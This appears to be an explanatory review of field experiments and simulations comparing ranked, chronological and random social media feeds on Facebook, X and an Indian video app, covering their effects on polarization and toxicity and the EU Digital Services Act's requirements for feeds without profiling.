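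Even after the largest correction in the table, the ranked feed has less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. The emergency measures could explain the whole gap only if they had cut such content by 41 percent, on the measure Guess and colleagues used, for all three months. Instagram's ranked feed also had a smaller share of untrustworthy content, by 18 percent, and the data that Bagchi and colleagues used cover only Facebook. The criticism therefore casts more doubt on the size of the difference than on its direction.

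Guess and colleagues replied that their finding holds for the algorithm as it was at the time, and they had acknowledged in the paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. *Science*, which had published the study, printed the criticism with an editorial titled "Context matters in social media". Its editor in chief, Holden Thorp, said that no correction was warranted but that readers needed to know about the concerns, especially with another election approaching. Meta said it had been open with the researchers about its actions. Thorp's and Meta's statements come from a *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

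The reply seems right but incomplete. A change in the ranked feed doesn't undo random assignment, so the experiment still gives a sound estimate of the difference between a chronological feed and the mixture of rankings Facebook ran during those 91 days. But the paper's abstract refers to that mixture as "the default algorithms", and few readers would take this to include emergency measures that the company partly withdrew before the study ended.

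Researchers could handle the problem by reporting results separately for each period. The groups remain comparable in any given week, apart from people who drop out, so researchers could compare the gap in untrustworthy content in late September with the gap in mid-November. To do this, they need to know when the ranking changed, but Bagchi and colleagues note that the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 measures are still not public. They also note that although the academics registered their plans in advance, no platform has to register changes to its algorithm, so a company that knew it was being studied could make its feed look better during the study. The committee's draft suggests a more ordinary motive in this case, since Facebook had been preparing for the election for more than a year and feared a repeat of the criticism it received after 2016.

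Researchers can no longer settle this question by repeating the experiment. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, as UTS notes, so the old measure of an untrustworthy source no longer exists there.

### What the null result on attitudes shows

Guess and colleagues expected the chronological feed to reduce polarization, political knowledge and participation. They detected no significant effect on issue polarization (how far apart people are on policy), affective polarization (how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other), knowledge of the campaign and the news, or turnout.

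"No significant effect" means that the data are compatible with zero, but they may also be compatible with other effects, and a confidence interval shows how large those could be. A companion experiment from the same project gives an idea of the scale. It paid some Facebook users $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election, and paid a control group $25 to stay off for one week. Iyer reports that leaving Facebook changed affective polarization by −0.031 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.062 to roughly zero. For Instagram, the estimate was −0.030, with an interval from −0.064 to 0.003. Neither estimate was significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. If a 100-point hostility scale had a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented figure), the largest reduction inside either interval would be about 1.3 points.

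That experiment removed the whole service, so its intervals do not apply directly to a change in the order of posts. They do make it unlikely that the surveys missed a large effect of three months of chronological feeds on the average participant. A small effect remains possible, and it could matter in a close election or build up over years.

The average effect could also be near zero because opposing effects canceled out. The chronological feed had less incivility, which might have reduced hostility, but more politics and more untrustworthy content, which might have raised it. Under its emergency measures, Facebook was also demoting hate speech and incitement in the ranked feed, so the control group may have had a calmer feed than usual, which could have hidden some benefit of chronological order. Correcting the figure for untrustworthy content does not address this possibility.

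Related experiments from the project had similar results. Removing reshared posts had no detectable effect on polarization, and neither did cutting posts from like-minded sources by about a third. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that reducing content from untrustworthy sources by about 70 percent had no measurable effect on attitudes or beliefs, even among people who had been seeing a lot of it. This suggests that the disputed gap in untrustworthy content was too small to change opinions much in three months. But the reduction removed only about three of the 250 posts that a typical participant saw on Facebook each day. The experiments also took place during the same election and under the same emergency measures, so they are not fully independent of one another.

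Iyer and Schroeder, one of whom worked at Facebook for more than four years, were not surprised by the null results, because people's views on matters they care about are fairly stable and rarely shift when one source of information changes for a few months while everything else stays the same. They also cite an internal Facebook study in which large changes to the algorithm had no effect on users' reported well-being. The researchers concluded that such general surveys were a poor way to judge a feed and suggested asking people about specific experiences with content instead. Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users for their reactions to individual posts and found that ranked posts left them feeling worse about the other side, though a reaction to one post may not last.

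The project's leaders, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, were also cautious. They suggested that three months might be too short, that the platforms had already been around for many years, or that people had plenty of other sources. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* reports that when Meta's Nick Clegg interpreted the results more broadly, Stroud said it was "not the statement we would make".

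The experiment used a switch-off baseline, and both groups had used ranked feeds before it began, so it matters how long the platforms had existed. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, which reports a later experiment on X, notes that studies of this kind could not determine whether earlier exposure had already shaped people's views. This experiment also could not detect equilibrium effects, because everyone else on Facebook kept a ranked feed and went on posting for it.

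Three months of a chronological feed would probably not change an existing user's politics much. She could expect to spend less time on Facebook, and to see fewer insults there but a larger share of posts from unreliable sources.

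## Why did switching X's algorithm on matter more than switching it off?

The Meta experiment only switched ranking off, but an experiment on X in the summer of 2023 also switched it on. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that moving users from the chronological feed to the ranked feed for seven weeks made them more conservative on several current issues. Moving users in the other direction for the same period had no detectable effect on their opinions.

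### Two experiments in one

X let users choose between a ranked feed, in the "For you" tab, and a chronological one, in the "Following" tab. The researchers could therefore run the study without X's cooperation by paying people to stay on one tab. The polling firm YouGov recruited participants from its US panel and accepted only those who said they used X at least several times a month. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 also completed the second, an average of 50 days later.

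In the first survey, 76 percent of people said they already used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24 percent said they used the chronological one. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds, which produced four groups.

| Feed before the study | Assigned to chronological | Assigned to ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 626 people (no change) | 580 people (switched on) |
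| Ranked | 1,841 people (switched off) | 1,918 people (no change) |

Each row is a separate experiment. The top row shows the effect of switching ranking on for people who had been without it, and the bottom row shows the effect of switching it off for people who were used to it. The bottom row has about three times as many people, so a small sample can't explain why it shows less of an effect.

Participants earned $2.50 for keeping to their assigned feed and returning for the second survey. About 85 percent said they complied always or most of the time. Some also ran a browser extension that recorded their feed, and 89 percent of them were on their assigned feed. The results held among people whose compliance the extension confirmed.

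About 18 percent of participants dropped out between the surveys. The dropout rate was almost the same for both assigned feeds, but about two percentage points higher among people who had to change feeds than among those who didn't. Gauthier and colleagues recalculated the effects under extreme assumptions about who had left and concluded that dropout did not explain the results.

### The effects in each direction

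The table shows differences in percentage points between people who changed feeds and people who started on the same feed and kept it. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the feed had no effect.

| Outcome | Switching on | 95% interval | p | Switching off | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | +5.2 | 0.7 to 9.7 | 0.024 | −1.6 | 0.230 |
| Prioritized issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | 0.7 to 8.7 | 0.023 | +0.9 | 0.400 |
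| Called the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | 0.8 to 10.2 | 0.022 | −1.0 | 0.452 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | 1.8 to 13.0 | 0.009 | −0.8 | 0.612 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | 0.5 to 7.0 | 0.025 | +0.2 | 0.855 |
| Followed any political activist | +2.3 | −0.1 to 4.8 | 0.061 | −0.7 | 0.335 |

The Republican issues included inflation, immigration and crime. Several of the intervals nearly reach zero, and a study that tests many outcomes will produce a few small p-values by chance. Gauthier and colleagues addressed this by combining all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (interval 0.04 to 0.21, p = 0.004), which is much harder to attribute to chance.

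The effect is still small, equivalent to a shift of 2.4 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20 points. In an interview for *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (Dolan, 2026), Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, agreed that the effects are small by the usual conventions, but pointed out that they took only seven weeks to appear and that people use these feeds for years.

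Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarization. The estimates were −0.004 standard deviations for switching on and 0.002 for switching off. The researchers suggest that such loyalties are too fixed to change in a few weeks, whereas many people hold less firm opinions about a war or a court case. The shift in opinion seems to have come almost entirely from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare the parties reliably.

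### How a follow list could preserve the effect

Gauthier and colleagues used the extension to collect the first 100 posts each participant would see on each tab. News organizations supplied 27 percent of the posts in the chronological feeds and 11 percent in the ranked ones, while political activists supplied 22 percent and 27 percent. Conservative posts were about 3 percentage points more common in the ranked feed and liberal posts about 1 point more common, although liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones in both. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had also found less news in the ranked feed, but suggested that ranking might make the remaining news more politically moderate.

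Gauthier and colleagues propose that people follow accounts they find through ranking, and that those accounts then appear in their chronological feed, as in Lum and Lazovich's simulation. Suppose a woman follows five friends and two newspapers. After a few weeks on the "For you" tab, she also follows two activists whose posts kept appearing there. If she then switches to the chronological feed, she will still see the activists' posts.

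| Accounts she follows | Posts per day from each | Share of chronological feed before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 friends | 2 | 20% | 10% |
| 2 newspapers | 20 | 80% | 40% |
| 2 activists | 25 | 0% | 50% |

If she now switches ranking off, half her feed will still come from activists. If they would have filled 55 percent of her ranked feed, a researcher who compares her two tabs that day will find a difference of 5 points, though ranking has raised the activists' share by 55 points since she first used it.

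The 2,387 participants who shared their X usernames provide some evidence for this. Among those who began on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on increased how much they followed conservative activists by 0.18 standard deviations (0.05 to 0.32). It had no significant effect on how much they followed liberal accounts or news outlets. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on whom people followed, so they evidently kept most of the accounts they had found through the ranked feed.

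After the seven weeks, the researchers also checked how the new follows had affected the chronological feed itself by looking at the "Following" tabs of people who had begun on that feed. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) in the group assigned to ranking than in the group that stayed on the chronological feed. There had been no such difference before the experiment. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and if a quarter of them began on the chronological feed, as in the full sample, the estimate is based on about 150 people.

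Even so, 9 points is three times the gap in conservative posts between the ranked and chronological feeds. The earlier recommendations may have changed the chronological feed by more than the difference between the two feeds.

The follow list is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Switching the algorithm on led about 4 more people in every 100 to follow a conservative account, but it changed the answers of 5 to 7 in every 100 on Trump and Zelensky. Some people who already followed conservatives may have added more, which this count would miss. But most of the change in opinion probably came from reading the ranked feed, and following a few new accounts may not be enough to sustain all of it. Opinions may also last on their own once people have formed them. Widmer described the follow list to Dolan as the "proposed mechanism", which seems suitably cautious.

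### Is the asymmetry real?

A significant effect in one group and an insignificant effect in another do not prove that the effects differ. A better test is to add the two effects, because their sum would be close to zero if switching the algorithm off undid what switching it on did.

On the combined index, switching on had an effect of 0.124 standard deviations and switching off had an effect of 0.017, slightly in the conservative direction. Equal and opposite effects would sum to zero, but these sum to 0.14, with an interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.24 when worked back from the published p-values. For engagement with X, the effects were 0.140 and −0.055, and the interval for their sum runs from about −0.04 to 0.21, which includes zero. So the effects were asymmetric for political opinions but not clearly so for engagement, where switching off may have reversed part of the effect of switching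 on.

Random assignment does not explain why the two groups responded differently, because people had chosen their own starting feeds. Those who began on the chronological feed had deliberately selected it. They were slightly older, more often white and more often college graduates (63 percent versus 56 percent), and they used X more for serious news. The comparison within each row of the first table is sound, but the difference between rows could come from past exposure to ranking or from the kind of person who turns ranking off.

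Gauthier and colleagues checked this in two ways. They reweighted each group to match the other on these characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They also used the characteristics to predict which feed each person started with. If the type of person mattered more than the feed, people predicted to be chronological users should have responded more strongly, whichever feed they had actually used. The researchers found no significant evidence of this.

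These checks cover only the traits the survey measured. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could affect both which feed a person chooses and how that person reacts to new content. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, makes the same point in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), though she calls the experiment rigorous. Someone who has long avoided recommendations might notice them more than someone who sees them every day.

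The averages in the four groups fit the idea of a lasting effect rather well.

| Group | Republican priorities | Trump investigations unacceptable | No positive view of Zelensky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed on chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Switched on | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Stayed on ranked | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Switched off | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

The group that stayed on the chronological feed differs from the other three, which are close together. This would be expected if ranking shifts people's opinions fairly quickly and the shift lasts. But seven weeks of ranking would then have to shift opinions about as much as the months or years that longtime users had, which is a little surprising. Also, most people who began on the chronological feed had probably used the ranked one at some point, since it was the default. If the effects of ranking never faded, these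 people should already have shown some of them. Perhaps their earlier exposure was brief, or came before Elon Musk bought the company and the content changed. Or perhaps the effects do fade, but too slowly for a seven-week study to detect.

It is also unclear whether the researchers planned to divide people by starting feed. *Social Media, Well-being, and Political Attitudes* (Hodler, 2023), the registration filed before the experiment, describes a comparison between two groups, one assigned to each feed. Its public part doesn't mention dividing people by starting feed, although some fields are hidden. Widmer told Dolan that the team had not expected the effects to be so clearly one-directional.

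The division matters a great deal. Comparing everyone assigned to ranking with everyone assigned to the chronological feed would give a weighted average of the two experiments, with the sign of the switch-off effect reversed:

0.24 × 0.124 − 0.76 × 0.017 = 0.02 standard deviations

That is too close to zero for a study of this size to detect. If Gauthier and colleagues hadn't divided people by starting feed, they would have had another null result like Meta's. The division was still reasonable, because they recorded each person's starting feed before assigning anyone, and because switching on and switching off are different treatments. But an unexpected result in a quarter of the sample needs to be replicated. The effect of switching on is fairly well supported for X in 2023. The claim that past exposure explains why switching off did nothing is plausible but less well supported.

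### What a switch-off test can miss

Nobody in the experiment had ranking switched on and then off again, so the evidence that its effects persist is indirect. It comes from the new follows among people who switched on, and from the lack of change among different people who switched off. A press summary from Nature Asia nevertheless states that the effects "endure even after algorithmic curation is removed". Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, another of the researchers, speaks of a "ratchet effect" in an interview for T-invariant's *Social Networks*, but also says that the team cannot tell how long the effect lasts.

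Researchers could test directly whether the effect persists by switching people from a chronological feed to a ranked one for seven weeks, then returning a random half of them to the chronological feed for another seven. If the returning group's opinions stayed where they were at the end of the ranked period, while those of a third group that never left the chronological feed didn't change, the effect would have persisted. To help explain why, researchers could save everyone's follow list on the first day and later show some of the returning group a chronological feed built only from that list. If those people's opinions drifted back while the rest of the returning group's did not, the new follows would be responsible.

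The experiment on X suggests a possible explanation for the null result from Facebook and Instagram. Gauthier and colleagues argue that people there may have kept their opinions because they still saw the accounts that ranking had led them to. They think this could also explain why experiments that paid people to leave Facebook have sometimes found political effects, since leaving removes those accounts too. But opinions would also have stayed the same after ranking was switched off if Facebook's ranking had never influenced them. The Meta experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities, and neither can the experiment on X, because it tested a different platform.

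X's ranking may also have had effects that other rankings would not. Zhuravskaya told T-invariant that the experiment cannot distinguish a deliberate preference for conservative posts from a system that promotes whatever holds attention. The ranking also promoted liberal activists, but people did not start following them in greater numbers, which hints at the second explanation. In another country or year, the same kind of system might favor the left.

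The baseline has changed since then. By December 2025, X was ranking the "Following" tab too, using its Grok AI to sort posts by predicted engagement and relevance, Social Media Today reported. Users can still choose time order from a menu, according to NDTV. In July 2026, X also began to give more prominence to replies from people a user follows (Moon, 2026, *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*). If researchers repeated the 2023 instructions today and asked half the participants to stay on "Following", they would be comparing two ranked feeds unless those participants also switched to time order.

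## What do random feeds, side-by-side audits and simulations add?

A chronological feed depends on which accounts a person follows, and the experiment on X suggests that ranking can change that list. A random feed avoids this problem on a service where people watch whatever the app serves them. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) tested a random feed on an Indian platform similar to TikTok. People saw fewer toxic posts but also spent much less time on the platform.

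### A random feed in India

The platform, which Kalra calls TipTop, has about 200 million users. They seldom follow one another, and most only view posts and share them through WhatsApp. In February 2023, TipTop gave 2 million randomly chosen users a random feed for the rest of the year, and kept 6 million others on the usual ranking as a control group. TipTop's terms of service allow such tests, so the experiment didn't need volunteers and avoided the recruitment problem that affected the Meta study.

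The main results cover the first month for 231,814 people who used the app in Hindi and had viewed at least 200 posts in December 2022. Kalra measured toxicity with Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how likely a comment is to make people leave a discussion, and counted posts scoring above 0.2 out of 1 as toxic. That low threshold includes some harmless posts, but other thresholds gave similar results. Most of the toxic political posts attacked Muslims.

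| Average per user in the first month | Usual ranking | Random feed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts viewed | 246.7 | 211.2 | −14% |
| Toxic posts viewed | 18.8 | 13.8 | −27% |
| Posts shared | 18.4 | 12.0 | −35% |
| Toxic posts shared | 0.47 | 0.38 | −20% |

Time on the platform fell by 35 percent, from about 7 hours a month to 4.5. About half of the drop in toxic views came from people looking at fewer posts, and the rest came from toxic posts making up a smaller share of what they viewed (6.5 percent in the random-feed group, compared with 7.6 percent in the control group).

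Kalra also found that users given the random feed became 18 percent more likely to share the toxic posts they saw. That figure averages each user's own rate. Pooling all users' posts gives a smaller rise of about 10 percent, from 2.5 to 2.8 shares per 100 toxic views. Over the same month, the rate for posts of all kinds fell from 7.5 to 5.7 shares per 100 views. The random feed evidently showed people fewer posts they wanted to share, but toxic posts were an exception.

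Kalra attributes this to people seeking out the content they like. Users did search more, but searches led to only 0.01 percent of the posts they viewed, so searching can't explain much. Perhaps people tend to share a fairly fixed number of such posts, so they would share a larger fraction of the ones they see when there are fewer of them.

The effects of the random feed varied widely between users. Kalra divided people into fifths by how much of their feed had been toxic before the experiment. In the top fifth, control users viewed 38 toxic posts in the month, and the random feed reduced that by 49 percent. Users in this fifth who got the random feed also viewed 23 percent fewer posts overall and shared 34 percent fewer toxic ones. In the bottom fifth, the random feed raised the number of toxic posts viewed from 10 to about 13, but users didn't share more toxic posts or use the app less.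 A rule imposing random feeds on everyone would therefore expose some people to more toxic posts.

After the experiment, Kalra surveyed 8,387 of the users and found no difference between the groups in political attitudes, such as support for a wealth tax. The survey was large enough to rule out differences of 5 percentage points. However, the average Indian social media user spends about 70 hours a month on such services, so 7 hours on TipTop would be only a tenth of that. Among people who had seen a lot of toxic content, those with random feeds also reported spending more time on other video apps, though the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.06).

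Kalra concludes that users' existing tastes matter much more than what the feed shows them. In Kalra's model of sharing, a 1 percent cut in exposure to toxic posts reduces toxic sharing by only 0.16 percent. But the model assumes that each user's feed matched their tastes before the experiment. If months of ranking had helped to create those tastes, the model would still treat them as the user's own. The experiment used a switch-off baseline, like Meta's, so it can't separate tastes that ranking helped to create from those users had anyway.

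### How random was the random feed?

Kalra describes the feed as a random draw from all posts in the user's language, but a footnote and an appendix describe a more complicated procedure. TipTop's software represents each user and each post as a list of numbers, and multiplies the two lists to predict how the user will respond. For the random-feed group, the software replaced each user's list every day with an invented one, picked at random from a small region around the control group's average, and then recommended posts to suit it.

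This can differ greatly from giving every post an equal chance. Suppose half of all posts are devotional and half are political abuse. Nine in ten users like only devotional posts, so their profile is (1, 0). The rest like only political abuse, so their profile is (0, 1). The average profile is (0.9, 0.1).

| Type of post | Share of all posts | Score for the average profile |
|---|---|---|
| Devotional (1, 0) | 50% | 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9 |
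| Abusive (0, 1) | 50% | 0 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 |

A uniform draw would fill half of everyone's feed with abuse, whereas a ranking for the average profile would show hardly any. The experiment shows some signs of the second pattern, since people with random feeds saw fewer toxic posts and more religious ones. But the posts in TipTop's random feed had 58 percent fewer views, on average, than the posts the control group saw, so the feed was not just a list of the most popular posts. Kalra suggests that this is because the average profile does not resemble any real user.

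The experiment removed personalization, so the 27 percent drop measures what matching posts to the individual adds, not what a uniform draw would do. The feed was not strictly a non-optimizing baseline, because its order still depended on the software's predictions.

### Two feeds for the same person

Kalra's data cover what people viewed and shared, but not whether they were glad to have seen it. Milli and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users about that in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked timeline and, at the same moment, the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. Because each person rated both timelines, differences between people can't explain the results.

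The table gives the effects of ranking relative to time order, in standard deviations. All of them are statistically significant.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility toward a political out-group | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings toward the other side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader wanted to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

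The survey helps show whether readers want the more emotional posts that ranking selects from the accounts they follow. Participants liked the ranked tweets slightly better than the chronological ones overall, but they liked the ranked political tweets less. The extra anger in political tweets therefore doesn't seem to be something they would have chosen. Some participants may have given the answer that sounded more respectable, and the survey can't rule that out.

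Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline from the ratings. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring of roughly twenty tweets. This timeline was less angry, partisan and hostile than the ranked one. But the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility, the timeline became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side.

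The third timeline drew on only about twenty tweets, half of them picked by Twitter's ranking. It also used ratings that people gave after reading the tweets. A platform would have to predict those ratings and would sometimes get them wrong.

### Comparing one ranking with another

To test whether hostile posts make people more hostile, researchers don't need a chronological or random feed; they can move only those posts and leave the rest of the feed alone. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this on X in the summer of 2024, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. *Science* published the study the next year as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

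Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feed on X. A language model flagged political posts that had at least four of eight features, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. After three days without changes, the extension altered some people's feeds for a week. In one experiment it pushed flagged posts far down the feed, and in the other it inserted extra flagged posts that matched the reader's politics. Each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds kept X's original order.

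| | Fewer flagged posts | More flagged posts |
|---|---|---|
| People who finished | 727 | 529 |
| Flagged posts seen, relative to control | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party afterward (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| 95% interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Anger while reading the feed (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |

The changes in anger did not show up in the survey after the experiment, so they were probably brief. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent on X, likes or reposts.

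Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and on Facebook their effects could have canceled out. Piccardi and colleagues changed the ranking of only one kind of content, which may be why they found an effect on feelings toward the other party. Their design is also less vulnerable to changes in the platform's ranking during the study. The extension rearranged whatever X served, so a change by X would have reached both groups, whereas Meta's emergency measures mainly affected the ranked group.

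The experiment estimates what would happen if X ranked hostile posts lower, but it does not show how X's ranking as a whole compares with no ranking at all.

The near-equal size of the two effects is also a little puzzling. Participants saw about 17 flagged posts a day before the changes began, so one experiment removed about 15 a day and the other added about 4. The added posts may have been unusually powerful, but both intervals almost reach zero, so one true effect could easily be several times the other.

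A longer study found a similar but small effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared five alternative rankings with the platforms' own on Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 participants over six months around the 2024 US election. Some of the rankings promoted constructive posts, and one added news from reliable outlets. On average, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other by 1.5 degrees out of 100. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Participants reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the rankings that added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. The extension that applied the rankings worked only on computers, so people who also used these services on their phones still saw the platforms' own rankings there.

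### What tests on individual users miss

All these studies changed or examined the feeds of a small fraction of users while everyone else kept the usual ranking. People who post for an audience therefore had no reason to change what they wrote. A person with a chronological feed still read posts by authors who had learned what the ranking promotes.

Statisticians call it interference when one person's outcome depends on which feed other people have. It can produce equilibrium effects, which appear only when everyone is switched. To see how much these can matter, let s be the share of users with ranked feeds and h(s) the percentage of all new posts that are hostile. Suppose a chronological feed shows hostile posts in proportion to their number, and ranking shows 1.5 times as many:

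hostile share of a chronological feed = h(s)

hostile share of a ranked feed = 1.5 × h(s)

Suppose also that 30 percent of new posts are hostile when everyone has a ranked feed. A test that moves 1 percent of users to time order hardly affects what people post, so it compares a ranked feed that is 45 percent hostile with a time-ordered feed that is 30 percent hostile. If everyone moved, the result would depend on how people changed their posting. They might write fewer angry posts once anger no longer brought them readers. But time order rewards frequent posting, so the angriest accounts might start posting all day.

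| | Authors become calmer | Angry authors post more |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ranking in the small test | 45 − 30 = +15 | 45 − 30 = +15 |
| Hostile posts if everyone has time order | 10% | 50% |
| Effect of ranking on the whole platform | 45 − 10 = +35 | 45 − 50 = −5 |

The small test gives the same result in both cases, although in the second case abolishing ranking would make feeds more hostile. Testing more users would make the estimate of 15 more precise but would not show which case is real.

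Kalra presents the lack of reaction from creators as an advantage, and it is one for measuring how an individual responds to a different feed. But Kalra's estimate that extending the random feed to all of TipTop would cost about 4 million rupees (roughly $48,000) in advertising revenue in the first month assumes that creators would not change their behavior.

Stray and colleagues say their design can't estimate these wider effects, but they expect them to be helpful. Less hostile users should share less hostile posts, and creators might become more constructive if that brought them readers. This is plausible for a ranking that directly rewards constructive posts, but harder to assume for chronological order. Stray and colleagues also suspect that six months was long enough to capture "equilibrium effects", but they mean that users had time to get used to their new feeds, and creators had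 no such reason to adjust.

A platform could learn more by giving random feeds to whole communities that rarely read each other's posts. TipTop recommends posts in each user's chosen language, so it could switch one language to random feeds and keep another on ranking. Creators who post in the first language would have a reason to adapt to the change. However, with only a handful of languages to compare, it would be hard to separate the effect of the feed from other differences between the communities.

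### Simulating a whole network

Researchers can switch everyone's feed at once in a simulation. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, used a language model to play 500 users, whose ages, incomes, religions and party loyalties came from a survey of American voters. At each of 10,000 steps, one user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. The model chose based on the user's biography and some recent posts.

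Each timeline had ten posts, five from accounts the user followed and five from strangers. The strangers' posts were widely reposted ones in the basic version and the newest ones in the chronological version. The two versions therefore differed in only half of the timeline, and the chronological one still showed strangers' posts, which a standard chronological feed leaves out.

Larooij and Törnberg measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same number of followers and approaches 1 if one person has them all. The figures below are averages over five runs.

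| Outcome | Basic version | Chronological version |
|---|---|---|
| Average followers | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Followers of the most popular user | 203 | 56 |
| Inequality of followers (Gini) | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Inequality of reposts (Gini) | 0.94 | 0.73 |

In Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, showing posts in time order made attention much more equal because popular posts no longer got extra exposure for being popular. But users still sorted themselves by party. In the basic version, about 92 percent of follows among users in the compared groups were between members of the same group, and time order did not reduce this share.

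The tendency of more partisan users to attract more followers and reposts grew stronger. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when the posts around them are unremarkable.

That last result calls for caution because partisanship explained only about 1 percent of the variation in followers before the change. In the basic version, the correlation between the two was 0.11, ranging from 0.01 to 0.14 across the five runs. Even a large relative increase could therefore leave partisanship a minor factor.

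Larooij and Törnberg argue that partisan sorting and unequal attention can arise without a recommendation algorithm. The basic version of their simulation did have a simple one, which promoted posts with many reposts. The chronological version is better evidence, but it supports the claim about sorting more strongly than the claim about unequal attention, because inequality fell a great deal in that version.

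It is also unclear how closely the simulated users resemble people. Larooij and Törnberg warn that language models are hard to interpret and have their own biases. They also note that they did not fit the simulation closely to real data. A model trained on a lot of text about American politics might exaggerate how strictly partisans keep to their own side. Two other language models produced similar patterns in the basic version of the simulation, but they could have the same bias.

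The simulation also leaves out much of what the small tests miss. It shows how a network of followers develops when everyone has the same kind of feed, but its users had no apparent reason to change their writing to reach more readers, and they couldn't get bored and leave. On TipTop, the people who had seen the most toxic posts cut back the most when their feeds became random. If the angriest users of a real network did the same when their feeds became chronological, the network could end up calmer than the simulated one.

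## What does the law require platforms to offer, and what do they provide?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to offer recommendations that are not based on profiling, but these can still be optimized. Platforms have responded with chronological feeds, lists of popular videos and, on YouTube, an empty home page. In 2025, a Dutch court found that Meta had made its option without profiling too hard to find and to keep selected.

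### Three articles of the Digital Services Act

Article 38 applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. For every recommender system they run, these companies must give users at least one version that works without profiling. The company decides what that option shows and does not have to make it the default.

Under Article 27(3), a platform with several ways of ordering content must let users choose between them at any time, using a control that is "directly and easily accessible" from the place where the ordering happens. A switch for the home feed therefore belongs on the home feed, not several menus away. Article 25 prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate people, or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, issue guidelines on particular practices, such as repeatedly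 asking people to make a choice they have already made. Both articles apply to smaller platforms too, though not to the smallest firms.

The DSA uses the definition of profiling in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Profiling means automatically processing personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person", for example to predict someone's interests or behavior (Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius, *The EU Digital Services Act*, 2025). Software that estimates how likely a user is to reply to a post is profiling that user. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius add that recommender systems also select advertisements, so users of very large platforms should be able to turn off profiling for those too.

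### Optimizing without profiling

A platform can select content to hold attention without evaluating the person who sees it. Suppose a video service has only pranks and cooking lessons. Seventy percent of viewers watch a prank for 40 seconds and a cooking lesson for 10, and the other 30 percent do the reverse. On average, viewers watch a prank for 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 10 = 31 seconds and a cooking lesson for 19.

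| Feed | Profiles the viewer? | Optimizes? | Average viewing time per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mix in random order | No | No | 25 seconds |
| Videos with the longest average viewing time | No | Yes | 31 seconds |
| Each viewer's favorite kind | Yes | Yes | 40 seconds |

The second feed shows everyone pranks. Without using any data about the viewer, it gains 6 of the 15 seconds that personalization would add to the random mix. The first two feeds could both satisfy Article 38, but only the random one is a non-optimizing baseline. The second feed also serves the 30 percent who prefer cooking poorly, since they would watch more of the random mix.

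Kalra studied a more realistic example in India, a "random" feed that ranked posts to suit a roughly average profile. This feed might well satisfy Article 38, even though it still depended on predictions.

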